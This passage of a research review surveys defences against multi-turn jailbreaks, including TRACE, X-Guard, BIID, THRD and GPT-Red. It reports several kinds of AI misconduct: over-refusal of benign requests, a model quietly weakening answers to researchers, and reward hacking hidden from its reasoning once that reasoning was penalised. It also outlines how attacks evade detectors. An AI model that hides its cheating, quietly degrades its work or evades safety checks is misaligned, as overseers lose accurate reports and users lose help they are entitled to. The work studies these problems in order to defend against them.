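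Anthropic knowingly blocks a band of benign and low-risk requests, which it calls a "safety margin", to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. It made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. On biology, Anthropic wrote that it had expected legitimate users to be frustrated but that misuse could be catastrophic. In the earlier inequality, this is the case where p is tiny and D is enormous. In August 2026 the company cut the biology blocks by about 85%, but kept them for fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A cut that large suggests that the first version blocked many requests it didn't need to.

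Anthropic at first handled requests about cutting-edge AI development differently. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 detected such work, it weakened its answer without telling the user. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations of the model. Anthropic apologised, and WinBuzzer (2026) reported that suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. A visible switch lets an attacker know that the last message set off the safeguard and try another, but an innocent user who isn't told may rely on a bad answer and has no reason to complain or look elsewhere.

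A model that passes some prompts to a weaker one is hard for outsiders to assess, even when the switch is visible. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

The approach also becomes harder to sustain as the weaker models improve. By October 2026, Anthropic's general-release Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had their own safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). A company can keep an older model running as the fallback, but that model falls further behind the best one, so a legitimate user whose request ends up there loses more.

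### Evidence from outside the chat

When the text doesn't show whether the user is a student or a thief, evidence from outside the conversation might help. Verified identity, an employer's registration or a record of published security work changes the prior odds of malice, and is harder to fake than a sentence in a chat. Suppose that 1 verified user in 100,000 is malicious instead of 1 in 1,000. The conversation that gave a 4.8% probability of malice now gives 0.05%, and the company can answer much more fully.

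Anthropic now sells the same model on two sets of terms. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, sets out three levels of access for security work:

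| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | What they must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business details, a description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to find their faults | Organisations only | Stricter security controls, background checks, evidence of professional testing | Two weeks |
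| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Authority to test such systems, and why the level below is not enough | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. An individual applying for the lowest level needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

There is a strong case for helping some users. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for organisations that secure critical software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Refusing everyone would have denied them the model's help with that work.

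But verification is easiest for people who already have credentials. A small testing firm without a recognised listing or accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a sample of recent work, among other things. An independent researcher can't go beyond the lowest level. The student in the example may have nothing to show except a passport and an interest in the subject. Approved users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain their data to look for misuse.

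Verification also gives the companies considerable power over a profession. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access to an earlier Mythos model. A security firm that Anthropic turns down has to compete with firms that have access.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. On its application page for businesses, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks for identification and details of the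 professional use, and says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

An identity check establishes who someone is and perhaps what job they do, but an employee with excellent credentials can still misuse the model. Anthropic therefore forbids some activities at every level of access, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and reserves the right to withdraw access. Still, knowing who a user is makes it easier to hold them responsible afterwards, which may deter some people whom a classifier would miss.

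Trusted accounts are also worth stealing, because a thief gains the owner's permissions. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply have only ordinary access to ChatGPT.

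## Training models to reason about the whole conversation

Safety training on single requests often fails in conversation, so the obvious remedy is to train on conversations. The simplest method is to collect multi-turn attacks, pair them with safe replies and fine-tune a model on the pairs. Later methods also teach the model to write an assessment of the whole conversation before it answers, or train it against an attacker that also learns.

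### Fine-tuning on attacks paired with safe replies

*X-Teaming* (2025) describes the training data for a simple defence called X-Guard. An automated planner wrote two to five attack plans for each of 10,000 harmful requests, and other models carried them out against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The jailbreaks took 5.1 turns on average. The developers replaced the harmful replies with refusals, which gave them 30,695 conversations. X-Guard is trained on two of these conversations for every ordinary example, and the ordinary examples are included to preserve the model's general abilities.

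*RED QUEEN* (2024) presents an attack in which the user hides a harmful purpose by claiming to want to stop someone else from doing harm. The accompanying defence, Red Queen Guard, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The training set has 11,200 such pairs, and a much larger model wrote the safe replies. Its developers report that the defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1%.

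X-Guard and Red Queen Guard both did much worse in tests reported in *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, August 2026). (The paper's method, also called TRACE, is the one with the three levels of action mentioned in connection with safe completions. It is unrelated to the October 2026 method of the same name, which trains only on single requests.) Miah and colleagues rebuilt the two defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and ran seven multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful goals. The average ASR was 74.9% with no defence, 44.4% with X-Guard and 37.5% with Red Queen Guard. Red Queen Guard hardly helped against ICON, an attack that uses forged documents, lowering the ASR from 86.7% to 80.0%.

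The 37.5% and "below 1%" figures can both be right because the seven attacks did not include Red Queen's own. A defence can be nearly perfect against the attack it was trained on and mediocre against others. X-Guard gave limited protection even against the attack that generated its training data, which still succeeded for 58.3% of goals, down from 90.8%.

A likely reason is that each training example gives the model the right reply without the reason for it. Any feature that separates the attacks from the ordinary conversations will lower the training error, whether it is a real sign of harmful purpose, a phrase that the attacking program tends to use, or just a sensitive subject. Miah and colleagues argue that defences of this kind mostly match new conversations against their training set. The over-refusal figures are consistent with that. On harmless requests that look dangerous, full compliance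 was 93.0% for the undefended model, 87.5% with X-Guard and 78.8% with Red Queen Guard. This evidence is indirect because nobody examined which features the two models had learned.

Developers can add harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks to the training set. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this with innocent requests presented in jailbreak style, such as through role-play. The model answers each prompt four times. If it complies at least once, one of those answers becomes the training target; otherwise, the prompt is discarded. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the filter kept 91% of prompts. Had refusals been spread randomly across prompts, the filter would have discarded only about 0.1% of them (0.175⁴) instead of about 9%. The discarded prompts account for roughly half of all refusals, so the method leaves out the prompts on which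 the model most needs correcting.

### How far training can reach beyond its examples

However many dialogues a developer collects, an attacker can write one that resembles none of them. The October method, *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes with a formula for what training on a limited set of examples can achieve:

risk after training ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the sum of the original model's probabilities of producing unsafe words across the situations an attack leads to. The share of B for which the training set has an example with the same harmful intent is ρ. On those examples, training has cut the unsafe probability by a factor of at least e^Δ. The allowance ε covers differences between an example and a real conversation, and L is any risk that training adds elsewhere.

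Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts the unsafe probability on its examples to 5% of what it was (Δ = 3), ε is 0.5, ρ is 0.8 and L is zero. The bracket is then 1 − 0.8 × (1 − e⁻²), or about 0.31. Even infinitely strong suppression would only bring it down to 0.2, because a fifth of the risk has no matching example. If 2ε exceeds Δ, the bound gives no reduction at all. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller bound does not prove that training made conversations safer than before, because B evaluates the original model in situations that the trained model encounters.

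Their method tries to learn more from single requests by weighting the words in a safe reply. It compares the model with a copy from which researchers have removed the refusal direction. A word counts as evidence of refusal if the normal model assigns it a much higher probability than the copy does. In "I cannot help", the strongest evidence is at "cannot", but the method gives some of the credit to the earlier "I", where the reply began to turn into a refusal. On rejected replies, it suppresses selected words together with their likely substitutes. Across five open models and seven multi-turn attacks, the mean ASR was 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for earlier methods. The new method had the lowest ASR in all 35 combinations. So training on single requests can also improve safety in dialogues. These percentages are not comparable with those of Miah and colleagues, who used different models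 and a different set of attacks.

### Writing an assessment before the reply

Another way to discourage superficial learning is to have the model reason before it replies. *STAIR* (2025) does this for single requests. It first fine-tunes a model to write its reasoning in steps. It then uses a tree search, which explores several continuations of each step, to find which steps lead to better answers. Finally, it trains the model to prefer those steps. Its 50,000 training examples cover both safety and helpfulness but include no multi-turn jailbreaks.

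Miah and colleagues found that STAIR's opening analysis usually determined its response, and that this analysis was based on surface features of the request. STAIR refused a question about where to "score" free sushi and a composer's request for a one-minute melody for an imaginary erotic film. But it gave harmful instructions when an attacker asked for them as the missing part of a film script, because it had classed the request as fiction and therefore safe.

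The August TRACE is meant to prevent this by making the model consider an innocent and a harmful explanation before it decides. At turn t, the model has the history Hₜ₋₁ and the user's new message qₜ. It writes an assessment zₜ, which the user does not see, followed by the reply rₜ:

P(zₜ, rₜ | Hₜ₋₁, qₜ) = P(zₜ | Hₜ₋₁, qₜ) × P(rₜ | zₜ, Hₜ₋₁, qₜ)

The assessment has four parts, in a fixed order.

1. The model lists any manipulation cues, with the turns where they occur. There are eleven possible cues. Some concern social pressure, such as flattery or a claim of authority. Others concern the shape of the conversation, such as gradual escalation or splitting a task. The rest cover reframing a request as fiction or as routine, exploiting an earlier refusal, and disguising the wording. A sensitive subject alone is not a cue.
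2. It makes the best case that the user is innocent and the best case that this is an attack, and scores each for plausibility from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the whole conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It names an action, which follows from the risk score by a fixed rule.

| Risk score | Conversation so far | Action | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | ALLOW | Full answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign | ALLOW | Full answer |
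| 3 | Heading towards harm | CAUTION | General help that does not advance the harmful aim |
| 4 | Disguised request for harmful content | DECLINE | Refusal or a safe alternative |
| 5 | Openly harmful | DECLINE | Refusal or a safe alternative |

The line between 2 and 3 depends on whether the user's turns together make a harmful direction apparent, beyond what any one turn would suggest. The line between 3 and 4 depends on whether a natural, helpful reply would have to contain harmful material, a test of the answer much like the one in safe-completion training.

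The two plausibility scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. Miah and colleagues borrowed the idea from a technique that intelligence analysts use to avoid settling on the first explanation that fits. They argue that separate scores can distinguish strong evidence on both sides from hardly any evidence, while a single ratio cannot. This distinction would not matter to an ideal reasoner, since under Bayes' rule only the ratio changes the odds. In practice, though, a model that has to argue for the innocent reading is less likely to overlook it. On the composer's request, TRACE found no cues, scored the innocent reading 8 and the harmful one 3, and supplied the melody. On the film script, it found three cues, scored the innocent reading 3 and the harmful one 7, and declined.

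Neither score explicitly accounts for how rare malicious users are. The training data contain more attacks than innocent conversations, which is the reverse of ordinary traffic, so a deployed version would probably need recalibrating.

### A label for every turn

The training data come from 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that are sensitive but benign. The researchers produced the attacks by running five published attack methods against three models. For the sensitive conversations, they took harmless prompts on touchy subjects and wrote up to three earlier turns leading up to each. These examples show the model how an innocent conversation can also escalate.

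The researchers then cut each conversation at every user message, so a seven-turn attack becomes seven training examples: the first message alone, the first two turns, and so on. Each example has its own label, so the model may learn from one attack to answer fully at turn 1, hold back at turn 4 and refuse at turn 7. Training that only attaches refusals to successful attacks gives the model much less guidance about the innocent-looking turns in the middle. *MTSA* (2025) instead handles these turns with a reward that takes account of what happens later in the conversation, so an early answer can lose credit for the harm it leads to.

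Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote TRACE's labels. To check them, two trained graduate students independently labelled 200 of the examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' choices of action agreed with each other at 0.92 and with Claude's at 0.81 and 0.82. That is good agreement, but Miah and colleagues note that Claude and the students differed most on the action, where a one-point difference in the risk score can turn caution into refusal. The small model therefore learns Claude's judgement of when to be cautious and when to refuse, including any mistakes.

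In the first training stage, the model learns to reproduce the assessment and reply in 12,500 examples. When the label is DECLINE, the reply is a safe refusal. When the label is ALLOW or CAUTION in an attack conversation, the reply is the attacked model's original answer. The model therefore learns to write CAUTION before replies that were never made more cautious, which the next stage has to correct.

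### Rewarding the assessment and the reply

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 5,700 more examples, which now include the sensitive but benign conversations. The model makes eight attempts at each. Each attempt earns three rewards, for the risk score, the cues and the behaviour:

R = 0.3 × R_score + 0.2 × R_cues + 0.5 × R_behaviour

What matters is how R compares with the average of the eight attempts. Training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

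The reward for the risk score is 1 for an exact match with the label, −0.2 for a score one point too high, −0.4 for one point too low, and −1 for anything further off. If the label is 4 and the model writes 3, it earns −0.4 and the action changes from DECLINE to CAUTION. Writing 4 when the label is 5 also earns −0.4, though the action remains DECLINE. The penalty depends on the size and direction of the error, regardless of whether the error changes the action.

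The behaviour reward partly compensates for this. A second, small model judges whether the reply refused, whether it had substance and how harmful it was. When the right action is DECLINE, each judgement gives a value from −1 to 1, and their average makes up 80% of the behaviour reward. The other 20% depends on whether the model's stated action fits its own risk score.

For example, two attempts at a conversation whose true score is 4 might both find two of the three labelled cues and add no false ones, so each earns (2 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5. The first attempt scores the conversation 4 and refuses. The second scores it 3 and gives a general answer that is informative but harmless. The judge gives the second attempt 0 for partial compliance, −1 for substance and 1 for harmlessness, which average 0. Its stated action fits its own score, so its behaviour reward is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

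| | Scores 4 and refuses | Scores 3 and answers cautiously |
|---|---|---|
| R_score | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| R_cues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R_behaviour | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.08 |

If seven attempts are like the first and one is like the second, the average score is 0.80. The mistaken attempt scores 0.72 below the average and the others score 0.10 above it, so the correction is strong. If all eight make the same mistake, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

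When the right action is ALLOW, a refusal is penalised as heavily as a harmful answer, which strongly discourages the model from refusing innocent users. The researchers also had to add a bonus for length, because the model otherwise drifted towards short, empty replies that earned some reward without risking a harmful answer.

When the right action is DECLINE, the scheme has the side effect of giving a bare refusal the full reward, while a refusal that also gives useful related information can lose marks for substance. Yet the model is instructed to offer a related alternative where a useful one exists, and not to begin with "I cannot". When TRACE declined the film-script request, its reply began with those words and offered nothing related.

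### What TRACE achieved

The main test used the same seven attacks and 120 goals. None of the goals had appeared in TRACE's training, but five of the attack methods had. The two new methods were Foot-in-the-Door, which escalates by small commitments, and AMA, which works through analogies.

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Average ASR | Crescendo | Foot-in-the-Door | AMA | Compliance with benign requests |
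|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 74.2% | 80.8% | 48.3% | 93.0% |
| X-Guard | 44.4% | 28.3% | 37.5% | 23.3% | 87.5% |
| Red Queen Guard | 37.5% | 20.8% | 47.5% | 28.3% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 10.0% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, first stage only | 29.0% | 40.8% | 35.0% | 29.2% | 90.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 14.2% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 93.3% |

TRACE had the lowest attack success rate on six of the seven attacks. STAIR did better on Crescendo, but it refused nearly half of the benign requests.

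Most of TRACE's advantage over STAIR in blocking attacks is confined to methods TRACE had trained on. STAIR had trained on no multi-turn attacks. On the five methods TRACE had trained on, its ASR averages 12.5%, compared with 35.2% for STAIR. On the two it had not, the averages are 19.6% and 22.1%. Out of 120 goals, TRACE blocked one more than STAIR on AMA and five more on Foot-in-the-Door. Still, TRACE performed about as well as STAIR on these two methods while answering far more innocent requests, and its ASR on each was less than half that of the undefended model.

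TRACE reduced ICON's attack success rate from 86.7% to 1.7%, and the first training stage alone had already reduced it to 2.5%. This result is somewhat suspect because attacks of this type use forged documents, which may be distinctive enough for the model to recognise without much understanding of the user's purpose.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from reasoning. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on TRACE's conversations without the assessments. X-Guard and Red Queen Guard used different data, so better examples could explain part of the performance gap between them and TRACE.

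TRACE's assessments changed as intended over the course of a conversation. In attacks, it flagged at least one cue in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It chose ALLOW in 97% of first turns and DECLINE in 76% of seventh turns. In ordinary conversations, it flagged almost no cues at any turn. When the harmful reading had a middling score of 5 or 6, TRACE shifted from refusing to answering as the innocent reading became more plausible, so scoring both readings was more informative than scoring only the harmful one.

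The same recipe worked on Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, cutting its average ASR from 77.0% to 13.8%. Llama's scores on tests of general ability hardly changed, apart from a rise on one reasoning test.

TRACE generates extra text at every turn to do this. It generated an average of 251 tokens of reasoning in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack, compared with 594 and 660 for STAIR. Because the assessment comes before the answer, users with harmless requests also have to wait for it.

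The compliance figure of 93.3% is an average over two sets of single prompts, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a biology student who is eight questions into a sensitive conversation. A defence that looks for escalation seems most likely to go wrong in that kind of conversation. The tests also covered only English text and small models. A larger model might need less help with the reasoning, or might be better at gaming the rewards.

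Repeated attempts also help the attacker. The success rate of a strong single-turn attack against TRACE on Llama rose from 11.7% with three attempts per goal to 38.3% with ten. The attacking programs responded to TRACE's replies, but none was designed with knowledge of the scheme. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knows the eleven cues could write messages that avoid them, or try to tamper with the assessment itself. They say the list should be extended as new tactics appear, which again means the defender responds only after attackers have begun using them.

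### Whether the written assessment governs the reply

Even when the model's assessment is sound, its reply may not depend on it. In the formula for TRACE, the probability of the reply rₜ is conditional on both the assessment zₜ and the conversation itself. A model could therefore learn to write the assessment that the labels require but base its reply on something else, such as a suspicious phrase in the last message.

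TRACE's rewards do not rule this out. One reward checks that the stated action fits the risk score, but both are part of the assessment. The judge compares the reply with the correct action, not the one the model wrote down. If the model mistakenly writes CAUTION and then refuses a request it should have refused, the reply earns full marks. Training therefore pushes the assessment and the reply towards the right result separately. They will usually agree when both are right, but the rewards do not require the reply to depend on the assessment. A direct test would be to replace the assessment of an innocent conversation with an alarming one, or the reverse, and see whether the reply changes.

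Rewarding what a model writes in its reasoning is also risky. Google published an example in October 2026 with its Gemini 4 Argon model, whose safety work Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's longer report on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In a small training run that did not feed into any released model, a penalty for such shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a similar run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the model continued to mention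 hacks about as often as before, which suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the change.

The incentives in TRACE are different. Google's model gained reward by using the shortcut and lost reward by mentioning it, so it had an incentive to conceal it. TRACE rewards the model for spotting a user's manipulation and for answering appropriately, and it can do both openly. There is less reason to expect concealment, and more reason to expect correct assessments that don't affect the reply. Training still puts considerable pressure on the reasoning, because the risk score, the cues and the match between score and action together make up 60% of the reward's weight, and the reply makes up 40%.

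Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody sets out to train its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that used a common penalty for drifting far from the model's original behaviour. The models learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them. One plausible explanation is that the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning, so keeping it incurred no penalty.

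Some researchers therefore avoid rewarding the reasoning during reinforcement learning. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Marius Hobbhahn describes training in two stages like TRACE's, except that the second stage rewards only what the model does, so that it doesn't learn to trick whoever grades its reasoning. He accepts that the first stage, where the model imitates written examples, still puts some pressure on the reasoning. A version of TRACE built this way would learn the assessment by imitation and then earn rewards only for its replies. That might make the assessments a more trustworthy record, but the model could also neglect them, and the rewards would no longer directly correct it when it underrates a threat.

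An unfaithful assessment does not harm the user if the reply is right, but it is a problem for developers who want to use assessments to explain refusals or flag conversations for review. It is also a problem under a new kind of attack, because a model that replies from memorised patterns may describe the danger accurately and then help anyway.

### Training against attackers that learn

The fixed training sets described so far record past attacks. Adversarial self-play replaces them with an attacker that trains alongside the defender. When the defender learns to resist one approach, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another, and these new attacks become training examples for the defender.

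In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one model play both attacker and defender, while a reward model decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives a safe reply to every attack, because if any attack still worked, the attacker could gain by switching to it. But real training need not reach equilibrium, and an attacker that has merely stopped finding new attacks looks much the same. "Safe" also means judged safe by the reward model, whose blind spots both players share. In practice, the method found more varied attacks and improved the safety of models already trained on human feedback.

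*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate attacker that learns to rewrite harmful requests over several rounds while the defender learns to recognise and refuse them. The attacker came up with combinations of tactics that the researchers had not seen before, which a fixed list like TRACE's eleven cues cannot anticipate.

A defender trained only against an attacker would learn to refuse everything, so it also needs to be rewarded for being useful. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains agents that use tools over many turns, rewards the defender for both safety and usefulness and gives the attacker the negative of the defender's average reward. It adjusts the weight of each task by how much the defender's results vary. The defender currently learns little from a task it always passes or always fails, but if it passes a task half the time, comparing the passes with the failures shows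 which behaviour made the difference.

OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, published in July, describe what they call the largest documented safety training run for a language model. Their starting point is that fixed sets of attacks are small, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. GPT-Red is an attacking model that trained against a varied group of defenders, all learning at the same time. In each round:

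1. The system picks a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, reads the results and revises, then submits a final version.
3. Automated checks reject attacks that a real attacker could not have carried out.
4. The defender faces the final attack. It earns a reward for resisting and for completing its original task, and GPT-Red earns one if the attack works.

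In one test, an attacking model with no special training succeeded more often when it could read each result and revise its attack than when it spent the same number of queries on independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries. An attacker in a multi-turn jailbreak can revise in the same way at every turn.

GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and in scenarios from a 2025 competition it found more attacks than human red teamers had. OpenAI used GPT-Red's predecessors in training each production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself in training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model up to that time, but write that robustness "remains far from solved".

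This shows that a leading company considers training against a learning attacker worth enormous computing power. It is weaker evidence about hidden intent, because the work concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Some of the training scenarios let GPT-Red build an attack over several turns, and jailbreaks are among its goals. But a model can resist most prompt injections by keeping track of who is entitled to give it instructions. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who is entitled to make requests, so the model has to work out what those requests are for.

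The reward is also harder to define than it is for prompt injection, where the agent has an original task and a program can often check whether the agent completed it. There is no such check for a series of questions about virology. Self-play can generate any number of attackers, but the defender also has to train on conversations with innocent people who ask nearly the same things, and someone has to decide what answer each person should get. TRACE had 600 of these innocent conversations, all synthetic.

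## Inferring intent at answer time without retraining

A developer who cannot change a model's weights, or who needs a defence before the next round of training, can have a model infer the user's purpose during the conversation. This usually means extra calls to a language model, with an instruction to state what the user is after and decide whether to refuse. TRACE trains a model to write such an assessment, while the methods here only prompt for one. These methods are easy to add to an existing product and to revise when attackers change tactics. But each call takes time and money, and the quality of the assessment is limited by the ability of the model that makes it.

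### Reading the request and the draft reply

In *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) infer intent twice in each turn. Their method, BIID, works as follows, with qₜ, rₜ and Hₜ₋₁ again standing for the user's message, the reply and the history:

1. A model L reads the message, states the purpose behind it and decides whether to refuse: (purpose, decision) = L(pre(qₜ)), where "pre" is a written instruction.
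2. If the decision is to accept, the protected model drafts rₜ from qₜ and Hₜ₋₁ as usual.
3. L reads the draft, infers what purpose could have led someone to ask for it, and decides again: (purpose, decision) = L(post(rₜ)).

The user gets the draft only if both checks accept. The second check is there because a cover story, like the film script that misled STAIR, can get past the first.

The researchers compared BIID with seven other defences that do not change the model's weights, using attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B. ActorAttack hides a harmful aim behind a chain of questions about related people and things.

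| Test | No defence | Best other defence | BIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, JailbreakBench goals | 23.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| ActorAttack, JailbreakBench goals | 47.0% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench goals | 22.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| ActorAttack, HarmBench goals | 37.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Recorded human jailbreaks | 57.9% | 14.1% | 1.4% |

These are very good results for a method that, as its formulas are written, doesn't take the conversation history as input. The first check stopped most of the ActorAttack attempts, so at least one message in those conversations must have revealed the purpose on its own. Two role-play attacks mostly got past the first check, but the second caught them. The history also affects the second check indirectly, because the draft depends on it.

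Many Crescendo attempts passed both checks but produced nothing harmful. Tong and colleagues think the attacker had softened the requests so much that the answers no longer served the original aim. So the low attack success rate for Crescendo is only partly due to detection.

The human jailbreaks come from a fixed collection, so nobody adapted them to BIID. BIID did little damage to answer quality on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The researchers did not test innocent requests on sensitive subjects, which a model told to look for hidden intent seems most likely to misjudge as harmful.

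### Tracking risk from turn to turn

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use the history explicitly. Their defence prompts a language model to make three judgements:

- The current turn gets a risk score Rₜ from 1 to 5.
- The history as a whole is safe or unsafe, depending on signs such as a role-play set-up, an increasingly sensitive subject, or earlier turns that form steps towards a harmful goal.
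- The last reply may or may not help someone do harm. This check runs only in some situations, such as when the current risk is medium or the conversation is at a late stage.

A formula combines them:

Fₜ = Rₜ + Λ(Rₜ) × Ω, where Λ(Rₜ) = 1 − (Rₜ − 1)/4 and Ω = √(αh² + βp²)

Here h equals a constant γ if the history check returned "unsafe" at the previous turn, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, p is γ or 0 depending on the previous reply. The constants α and β weight the two warnings. A penalty is added if the total score has not fallen over three consecutive turns. The model answers normally up to a score of 2, answers under safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

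Λ, which the paper calls a decay, reduces the influence of the history as the risk of the current message rises, not as time passes. The formula is equivalent to Fₜ = Rₜ + (Ω/4) × (5 − Rₜ), so past warnings move the score a fixed fraction of the way from Rₜ to 5. For example, if Ω were 2 (an invented value), a message that scores 3 would get a cautious answer on its own, but the warnings would raise its total to 4 and the model would refuse. Old turns do not fade unless the history check stops flagging them as suspicious.

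Because both warnings come from the previous turn, the reply check cannot stop the reply it examines. If a mild-looking message draws out a harmful answer, the user still receives that answer. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful reply rarely completes the harm, so raising the score for the next turn is soon enough. The late check still helped in their tests, where removing it raised the ASR of the automated attack X-Teaming from 1.6% to 17.1% on Llama-3-8B.

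The other attack was Tempest, which explores many branches of a conversation at once. The ASRs below are for HarmBench goals. Over-refusal is the share of prompts refused in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | X-Teaming | Tempest | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
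| Llama-3-8B with THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

Two older defences that judge each message separately also did well against Tempest, with ASRs below 7%, but X-Teaming succeeded against them on 17.5% to 86.2% of HarmBench goals. Reading the history therefore matters for some multi-turn attacks but hardly at all for others. The order of the earlier turns matters less than their content, since shuffling them before the history check raised Tempest's ASR on a second set of goals only from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

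Most of the wrongful refusals came from the current-turn check, which reacted to words like "kill" in a question about killing a computer process. But XSTest consists of single prompts, so it can't measure how often the history check would misjudge an innocent conversation. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the session, so a single mistake would lock out an innocent user. If innocent users on a sensitive subject had a 2% chance of a wrongful refusal at each turn, independently, about a third would be locked out by turn 20. Removing the lock raised X-Teaming's ASR from 1.6% to 5.2%. Ma and colleagues concede that the lock may be too conservative for a general-purpose system.

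THRD is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on a single consumer graphics card. Most of that time went to the history check. Better hardware would help, but the check has to process more text as the conversation grows.

### Combining the risk of several turns

Some systems score each turn separately and then combine the scores into one number. Averaging the scores fails because mild turns dilute a dangerous one, and an attacker can add as many mild turns as they like. Suppose the four turns of an attack score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, while every turn of a legitimate security lesson scores 0.4. The attack averages 0.325 and the lesson 0.4, so averaging ranks the lesson as more dangerous.

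Weighting later turns more heavily doesn't solve the problem because, as Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*, a weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it. If every turn scores 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 0.7, the alarm never goes off, however long the conversation continues.

Here are the scores that several rules give the two example conversations:

| Rule | Attack | Lesson |
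|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Average, with weights rising from 1 to 2 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Sum that keeps 50% of the old total each turn | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Sum that keeps 90% of the old total each turn | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Sum of the excess over a baseline of 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Sum of the excess over a baseline of 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The maximum gets the order right, but it crosses a threshold only when a single turn does, so it misses an attack in which every turn scores 0.3. It also never falls, so one misread message keeps an innocent user flagged for the rest of the session.

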